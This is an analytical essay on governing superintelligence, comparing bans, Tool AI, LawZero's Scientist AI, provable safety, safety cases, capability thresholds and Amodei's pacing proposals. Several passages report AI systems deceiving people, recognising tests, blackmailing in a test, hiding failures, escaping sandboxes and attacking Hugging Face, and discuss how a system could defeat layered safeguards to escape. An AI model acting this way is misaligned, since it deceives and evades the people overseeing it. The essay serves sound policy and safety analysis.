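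These remedies work only if the ban ends in an orderly way. If an agreement collapsed during a political crisis, each state would have reason to use all its chips before its rivals did. A state that expected the collapse would also have reason to stockpile chips. The build-up problem is therefore a good argument against a short pause with no plan for ending it, and a weaker one against a ban that also covers chips and research.

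In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose also expected alignment research to stall during a pause, and researchers to start believing plausible theories that they couldn't test on new models. This seems likely eventually, but probably not in the first years. Today's models can already deceive people and recognise tests, and researchers are far from understanding how. A pause could let them catch up, as long as they could still run and examine existing models. A pause that came much too early could still do harm because, as Bostrom notes, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when the danger was real.

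A ban might also leave superintelligence to less careful developers. Bostrom lists projects that go underground, move to uncooperative states or continue under a national security exemption. A military project could be more secretive than a company, give more weight to destructive uses, and help a small group seize power. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence and a secret project a 40% chance. A ban that stopped the company would still lower the total risk if the secret project had less than a one in four chance of building superintelligence. It would lower the risk by more if the secret project would have gone ahead even without a ban.

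Supporters of a ban can reply that a secret project would have far fewer chips and researchers and couldn't openly hire people or buy equipment. This argument is convincing for a criminal group or a small company, but much less so for a state that has exempted its own armed forces, because that state could give them chips and staff from the companies covered by the ban. A good ban would therefore have to bind governments as well as companies, which would make it harder to negotiate.

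### Surveillance and concentrated power

Better design can reduce some dangers of a ban but not remove them, because they come from the same powers that make the ban work.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been harmless or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that would destroy civilisation by default. He suggests that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, the police might have had to watch everybody all the time. He describes a system in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom warns that such a system could serve a tyrant, but he thinks it might be the only protection against some black balls.

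A ban on superintelligence would become more intrusive the longer it lasted, unless governments accepted a growing chance that someone would break it. As long as training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, governments can enforce a ban by watching only chip factories and data centres, much as they control plutonium without searching ordinary houses. But as better training methods reduced the number of chips needed, governments would also have to watch home computers or researchers. Courts, warrants and outside audits could limit abuse, but they would not reduce the number of places inspectors had to watch.

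The former White House adviser Dean Ball made a different criticism of the Statement on Superintelligence, which would allow superintelligence once scientists agree that it is safe. Marketing AI Institute reports that Ball asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without building one first. Governments would then need an approved institution to build it, and they already control armies and police forces. The ban could therefore give a few governments sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. Mowshowitz writes that Ball thinks any practical version of the proposal would be much less pleasant to sign. Ball also thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

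The body that enforces a ban doesn't have to build anything itself, just as nuclear inspectors don't make bombs. Developers could gather evidence about safety from weaker systems built in the same way. But a superintelligence might behave differently from those systems, so at some point somebody would have to build the first one without complete proof that it was safe. Ball is right that whoever got permission would gain enormous power. A permanent ban would avoid this problem, but it would also give up the benefits for good.

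Power could also become dangerously concentrated without a ban, if one company or state built superintelligence first. According to Wiblin, Ball himself worries about the power imbalances that could follow if AI companies were worth $50 trillion. Whether a ban would reduce this danger therefore depends on who would control the technology with and without one. Under MIRI's current draft treaty, neither the US nor China could act alone. But the rest of the world would have little say, and the two governments might find it convenient to keep it that way.

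Belrose thinks that even an achievable global pause would do more harm than good, because enforcing it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Someone who considered such a tyranny as bad as extinction would support a ban only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than it increased the risk of tyranny, for example by removing five percentage points of the first and adding two of the second. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either change, but counting chips in a few hundred data centres would presumably increase the risk of tyranny much less than requiring a camera in every laboratory.

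### A temporary ban that never ends

A ban could also outlast its purpose. Bostrom compares the people deciding when to launch superintelligence to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who always decides to get in a little later. Waiting one more year looks prudent each time, even if waiting forever would be a mistake. Officials are rarely very old or seriously ill, so they lose little by waiting, and by the time they are old, others will have taken their place. A company that pauses alone has to resume work once its rivals catch up, but a worldwide ban would leave no rivals to force a decision.

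Earlier moratoriums have had different outcomes. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling and planned to review it by 1990, but it is still in force. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules matched to the danger of each experiment. The Statement on Superintelligence includes no comparable rules for allowing work to resume, so opponents of lifting the ban could always ask for more evidence.

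A permanent ban would be vastly worse than a long one for people who count the interests of future generations. By the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, waiting a century would lose almost none of the future's potential value. But if humanity needed superintelligence to fulfil its potential, a 1% chance of never building it would be as bad as one percentage point of extinction risk. For people who count only the interests of those now alive, the difference between a permanent ban and a long one is much smaller, because most of today's adults would be dead before a 50-year ban ended.

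Governments could make a ban expire unless legislators voted to renew it, and publish in advance the tests a system would have to pass. But companies and states would prepare for the expiry date by collecting chips, and the ban could end in a race before anyone had learned to control the technology. A ban that continued by default, however, could easily become permanent.

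## Making AI systems safe by default

Nobody would need a ban if developers could make very capable AI safe in the first place. People use "safe by default" for three ideas. One is a forecast that ordinary training will produce well-behaved systems without much special effort. Another is an approach to design that leaves out the properties that make AI dangerous. The third is a legal rule that presumes a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. If the forecast were reliable, governments would have much less reason to adopt the design approach, the legal rule, or a ban.

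### Whether ordinary training is enough

Early warnings about superintelligence often described a machine that pursued a badly chosen goal to extremes, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Developers have instead built systems that learn from human writing. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that a model can't predict this writing well without learning human norms. To continue a story about a broken promise, for example, it has to represent that the person the promise was made to will feel wronged and may expect an excuse. Later training then only has to bring out good conduct that the model can already represent.

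On this view, AI misbehaviour also resembles human misbehaviour. Models bluff, flatter and cut corners much as overworked employees do, so clearer instructions and better checking should help. Cosmos Institute cites research in which Anthropic found a pattern of activity corresponding to desperation inside one of its models. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the model used blackmail more often in a test. They traced the pattern to the model's training on text.

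This evidence isn't very reassuring, because models learn from human writing, which contains blackmail as well as kindness. Some people behave decently as employees but terribly once nobody can stop them, and that writing describes both kinds of behavior.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* argues against the forecast. Models that imitate people may also imitate their goals, such as staying alive. More capable models are better at finding actions that training rewards, including ones their developers never thought to forbid. A weak model trained to please its raters might flatter them, whereas a much stronger one might hide a failed experiment so well that they never find out. Misbehaviour could therefore get worse as models improve, even if today's models do well in tests.

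No AI in real use has yet caused a catastrophe, but this is limited evidence that AI will be safe by default, because a system too weak to take control wouldn't have caused one whatever its aims. *Alignment By Default*, an essay written before ChatGPT, described how AI could turn out safe by default and gave this only about a 10% chance. Even someone who put the chance at 80% would have good reason to want another safeguard.

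### Tools that lack a dangerous property

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded FLI, argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing those tasks well). Humans combine all three, so an AI that did so at a higher level could replace or overpower us. Aguirre wants developers to build "Tool AI" instead, which is weak in at least one of these properties or comes with guarantees that people can control it.

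A self-driving car acts on its own but can't do much except drive. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is better than any person at a narrow task. An AI adviser could know all of medicine and law but only answer questions. Developers could also combine several limited systems, with ordinary software passing work between them and people making the important decisions.

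AI tools could provide many of the benefits that a ban on superintelligence would delay. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations, about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as GPT-4. Even MIRI's draft treaty would leave a project of that size unrestricted. Aguirre concedes that curing every disease would take longer without more powerful AI, and calls this "a real cost".

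As a backstop, Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of any connected AI system at 10²⁰ operations a second. The speed limit would cover a swarm of agents, which a limit on training alone could miss. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second to process text as fast as a person does, so a company could still run 10,000 to 100,000 such models together without breaking the speed limit.

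### An AI that predicts but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, a system that is general and intelligent but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the design, in which the system's only "actions" are calculating how probable different answers are.

LawZero would first rewrite the training data to separate what people say from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so, and the system would have to work out how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose 70% of such products are safe, companies with safe products always say so, and companies with unsafe products say so 80% of the time. The company's statement then raises the probability that its product is safe only from 70% to about 74% (0.7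 ÷ 0.94), whereas a model that imitated company statements would call the product safe.

LawZero would also never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions. If a government published a prediction that a bank would fail, for example, frightened depositors could withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could therefore learn to make self-fulfilling ones. LawZero would instead train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data, so the system would get no reward for influencing the world.

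Finally, the system would act as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer or letting another AI act, separate software would use the system to estimate how much doing so would raise the odds of a specified harm. If the increase was too large, the software would block the answer or action.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one too likely to cause a specified harm even with the guardrail in place:

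probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well in training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated false assurances. If a plan needed 20 of them and each had an independent 10% chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in training rewards harm. But nobody has measured either number for a real system, and a single hidden flaw could cause all 20 false assurances at once. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents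 built around the predictor. It specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case based on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for other companies' models. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI is therefore a serious research programme, but not yet an alternative that a government could require companies to use.

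### Whether tools would stay tools

Anyone with full access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent. A short program could list possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to raise profits, carry it out and repeat. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to keep an extremely general and capable system from becoming autonomous. He suggests training such systems to be poor at planning, or to avoid answering questions about what to do, but either would make them less useful.

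LawZero expects people to build agents and wants its predictor to check the agents' actions. These checks would help only while they stayed in place, so developers would have to stop anyone from removing them or stealing the predictor. That is still a more familiar problem than giving a superintelligence good aims, because companies already know a lot about protecting valuable software.

Agents also sell better than tools. An agent could negotiate a whole deal overnight, whereas a tool would draft the contract and leave the rest to a lawyer. To counter this incentive to build agents, Aguirre would make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that are strong in all three properties, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of tools would face the ordinary, milder liability rules.

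Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 billion more than a tool, but had a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $20 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would choose the tool. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss would be only $5 billion and it would choose the agent. If an accident caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Liability could make tools more attractive when companies can pay for the damage, but it can't deter the worst accidents by itself. Aguirre therefore also wants criminal penalties for reckless executives, court orders to stop dangerous projects, and licensing.

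### Mathematical guarantees

Other researchers want to prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components: a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, and the specification would set a minimum blood sugar level. The verifier would try to prove that the pump's software keeps blood sugar above that minimum in every situation the model covers. If the model left out the effects of exercise, a patient's blood sugar could still fall too low during a long run.

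Many doubt that such guarantees can scale to advanced AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that neural networks are hard to prove safe, and that most safe-by-design approaches either avoid them or differ greatly from standard training. One alternative is to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) observes that a physicist could write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother. Much of what makes AI useful may be just as hard to write down as code.

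*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed, reliable system of proof will fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases, however much computing power it has. But engineers don't need to certify every possible system. They can choose designs simple enough to check, though these may be less capable.

Supporters can also try to prove things about an AI's surroundings instead of the AI itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verifying that an agent can operate only within approved computers, and expects AI coding agents to make this kind of work much cheaper. That could prevent some of the kinds of escape from test environments that have already happened. But a proof about software could not rule out an agent persuading an employee to let it out, because that would require a mathematical model of the employee. People would also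 still have to describe the world and the harms they want to avoid, even if AI can write the proofs.

In November 2025, the British research agency ARIA (2025) explained that it had abandoned its selection of a team for one major part of its Safeguarded AI programme and would expand its work on mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the expected first areas of application. Work in these areas is useful, but it is a long way from guaranteeing that a superintelligence is safe.

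### Safety cases and licences

Governments could require developers to provide evidence of safety without telling them how to design their systems. Developers could present this evidence in a safety case, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which quotes this definition, traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Under a licensing system, a regulator would review the case and decide whether the developer could go ahead, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft and drug regulators approve medicines.

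Aguirre proposes requirements that become stricter as a system gains more of the three dangerous properties.

| Type of system | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three properties | Spam filter | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | AlphaFold | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Expert adviser that only answers questions | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
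| Strong in all three | Agent that can run a company | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on risk, with a permanent off switch and other safeguards |
| Above either compute cap | Any system | Prohibited | Prohibited |

This approach suits AI less well than aircraft. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. An AI agent, unlike an aircraft, might gain new abilities when its owner connects it to the internet, so its safety case would need updating whenever its tools or uses changed.

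### What a developer would have to show

Suppose a company wants a licence for an AI that runs drug research better than any team of scientists. It designs molecules, orders laboratory work and writes its own software. The regulator requires the chance of major harm to be below one in a million for each project. The company can't argue that the system is too weak to cause harm, so it has to show that the system won't cause harm or that something would stop it.

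Testing alone would be very expensive. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million independent test projects without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and a system that could recognise the tests might pass all 3 million and still be dangerous.

Scientists could check some of the system's work without being as capable as it is. For instance, they could test a new medicine in a clinical trial or run a mathematical proof through a proof checker. But they might not notice that one step in a 10,000-step manufacturing process produced a dangerous by-product. The company could restrict the system to work that people can check, which would make it more like one of Aguirre's tools.

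The company could also hire experts to look for ways the system might escape. If the system is better at hacking than the experts, their finding none would be weak evidence that it can't escape. A second AI could supervise the first, but it would need its own safety case.

Combining safeguards helps only if they fail for different reasons. If training, containment and supervision each had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a million. But a capable system trying to escape would look for a single flaw that defeats all three. A one in 1,000 chance of such a flaw would raise the total risk to about 1,000 times the regulator's limit.

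No company could honestly make this case with today's methods. A superintelligence would be even harder to assess because it would be better than its evaluators at almost everything.

### A burden of proof compared with a ban

A law that requires a safety case for superintelligence would in effect prohibit it for as long as nobody can make one. A developer that solved the safety problem could get a licence, so companies would have a commercial reason to pay for safety research. But a licence would not require the public support that the Statement on Superintelligence demands, unless legislators added that condition.

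To prevent superintelligence, the law would also have to require convincing evidence of safety before training begins. Drug companies can make a new medicine and then test it on a few volunteers, but a superintelligence might escape during testing. Under Aguirre's table, developers of systems strong in all three properties would need only an approved plan before training, and the full safety case before release. If better methods let a company build superintelligence below the compute caps, a regulator could let the company build it before anyone had shown it was safe. Aguirre warns of enormous pressure to use an expensive system once it exists.

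A strict burden of proof could also forbid more than a ban on superintelligence would. By Aguirre's definitions, the best agents of late 2026 are arguably already strong in all three properties, and their developers can't guarantee that the risk stays below a low limit. A regulator that enforced the rule literally might have to take them off the market. If it relaxed the standard to keep them available, companies could later ask for the same leniency for far more dangerous systems. The evidence requirements would therefore have to become stricter as capabilities grew.

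Regulators might also come to depend on the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators would be under at least as much pressure to delegate, since companies understand their own models best and governments want to stay ahead of rivals. A national licensing system would leave foreign developers free to continue, and a worldwide one would need much the same inspections and agreements as a ban. Aguirre would keep the compute caps in place, regardless of any company's safety case, until governments agreed internationally to raise them.

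## Gradual deployment and a slower pace of development

Under a licensing system, developers must provide evidence of safety before release, but people learn much of what they know about a technology by using it. Supporters of gradual deployment therefore want companies to release AI in small steps. Since the summer of 2026, some of the most prominent supporters have also wanted the steps to come more slowly.

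### Learning from each release

Testing before release misses rare faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations. A company that tests the model in 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing such an answer, while a million users having one conversation each would see about 100. If the model is still weak, those answers do limited harm, and the company can correct the fault before it trains a stronger model.

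OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, gives the best-known version of this reasoning. OpenAI wanted to deploy less powerful systems first to minimise situations in which developers have only "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition would also give people and institutions time to adapt. For example, a school that sees chatbots write mediocre essays can change its exams before they write excellent ones. And developers could use each generation of models to build defences for the next, for instance by having AI help people check the work of more complex systems.

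OpenAI's view of caution has changed several times. In 2019 it released its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse. In 2023 it expected to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and thought developers might eventually need to get outside review before training or agree to limit the growth of compute. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as suited to a world in which AGI arrives in one jump. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and wrote that in such a world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It said it might still limit a dangerous model to trusted users, or release only the model's outputs.

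Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025), he thought it inclined the company to release models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This burden of proof matters because nobody will have incontrovertible evidence against a model with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, so a company that requires such evidence before holding a model back will release it.

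Later in 2025, OpenAI suggested that the whole field might need to decide whether to slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. In August 2026 it slowed its frontier development to strengthen its safeguards, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*. The next month Altman backed a slower pace for the industry and accepted that this would have a downside, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

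One reason for the change is that gradual release only makes the public's exposure gradual. Companies train and use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company could follow every rule about releases and still lose control of a model that no customer had used.

### Safeguards tied to capability thresholds

Several companies have adopted policies meant to cover this earlier period too. Under these policies, a company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and decides which safeguards a model with that ability will need. It then tests its models for the ability as they improve. If a model has the ability before the safeguards are ready, the company is supposed to hold the model back or, for the most dangerous abilities, stop developing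 it.

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

Companies have kept some of their promises about safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and filters because it could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone make a weapon. Two months later OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent.

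AI companies have weakened their promises to stop development. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. The new policy provided for a delay mainly when Anthropic was both leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had already changed its policy in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

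The best-documented pauses had other causes. OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). That is close to what the 2023 policy would have demanded, but Anthropic chose the standard at the time and could have chosen a lower one. Thresholds have therefore been fairly good at making companies add safeguards, but there is little evidence that they can make a company stop when stopping would be expensive.

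### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society would have time to adapt even without a deliberate slowdown. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through the economy. That spread is slow. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. In hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill people, safety rules slow adoption further.

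They also deny that greater intelligence automatically brings control over people. An AI might design a better drug than any chemist, but it would still need a laboratory, a clinical trial and a regulator's approval before the drug reached many patients. People would have a chance to notice a problem at each stage. Companies can add more safeguards by giving an AI only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs, much as banks limit what one employee can transfer.

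Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policy to build resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents no matter who has AI. To deal with AI-written phishing emails, for instance, they would improve email filters and browsers instead of trying to keep language models away from criminals. They would also fund defenders, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards. A ban on superintelligence would require restrictions of this kind.

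Their view on superintelligence has narrowed. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that this AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

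The slow spread of AI protects people best when its users are hospitals, banks and schools. It protects them much less when a company uses a model to improve its own models, because the company is its own customer and doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new building. Slow adoption also doesn't limit an agent that breaks into other people's computers. So the essay gives good reasons to expect slow change in most jobs, but weaker reasons to expect it inside AI laboratories, where the danger of losing control is greatest.

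### The proposal to pace the frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies warned that automated AI research could move faster than people can understand or control its results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that research. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division.

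The employees wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone and nobody has the means to slow everyone down. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Their proposal is close to MIRI's request for an off switch, and someone could support it without deciding whether superintelligence should ever exist.

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In September, he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging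 Face could take over much of the internet's hardware and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements between competitors could be illegal.
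3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The other two depend on people it doesn't control.

Many researchers asked for a six-month pause in 2023, and Amodei still thinks it would have made little sense. The models of that time could barely act as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Amodei compares trying to do so to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

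This seems right about alignment research, but extra time had other uses. Governments could have spent 2023 and 2024 learning to track chips and negotiating inspections, neither of which requires a capable model. The argument also doesn't show when to stop. Each year's models will be more informative than the previous year's, so a developer could always use it to justify building one more generation. At some point the danger of building the next model has to outweigh what researchers would learn from it.

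### The five principles of November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could block both releases and internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
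- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders the access that Anthropic offered in September.
- **A speed limit.** A company could not immediately use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
- **Pacing the frontier.** Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

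The law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as adding that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care.

Anthropic also described steps it was taking without a law requiring them. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that would make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many with the help of its models, a good example of using AI to build defences. It had also paused the general release of new frontier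 models until it could detect misuse better. Parekh notes that Anthropic calls these steps experiments, so it could end them.

The 14 days are much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the gap to pressure from investors, who had bought shares when Anthropic went public earlier that month. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week training delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

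### How much time a waiting period buys

A wait of 90 days does not delay progress by 90 days, because the company keeps working with its older model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses

*w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Length of wait | New model 25% faster | New model twice as fast | New model five times as fast | Most generations a year |
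|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3 days | 7 days | 11 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 12 days | 30 days | 48 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 18 days | 45 days | 72 days | 4 |

The wait therefore has the largest effect when AI is speeding up research the most. It may be most valuable as a limit on an intelligence explosion. If each model must wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be only about four generations of models a year, however fast they work. A 14-day wait would allow 26, which is hardly a limit.

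Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, has estimated the effects with a more detailed model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the acceleration, would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research would continue, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. All of these estimates are very uncertain.

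Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule covers every small improvement, but Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by improving a model in many steps, each too small to count as significant, so regulators would have to compare each new model with the last one that had completed the wait.

### What binds the companies now

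None of Amodei's five principles is federal law. The closest thing to a national policy on frontier safety is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they don't break into systems in unintended ways.
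2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with them.

Large banks already organise their controls this way, and it could catch real failures. At OpenAI, for instance, an outside auditor might have asked why some agents could reach the internet. But the signatories did not agree to any limit on capabilities, waiting period or condition for stopping, so a company could follow all four layers and still build superintelligence as fast as possible.

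The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", but Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as if the work were finished. The vice president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. An order Trump signed in June set up a government review of frontier models before release, but that review is also voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

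California and the EU have binding rules for AI developers, but neither limits the pace of AI research. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and the maximum fine is less than a millionth of that. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. The EU's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover are a much stronger deterrent.

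### Whether slowing down is enough

People who want a ban object that learning from failure doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After Amodei's first essay, Häggström took him to be proposing to slow to 50, which would still send the car over the edge. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström thought 85 was more accurate.

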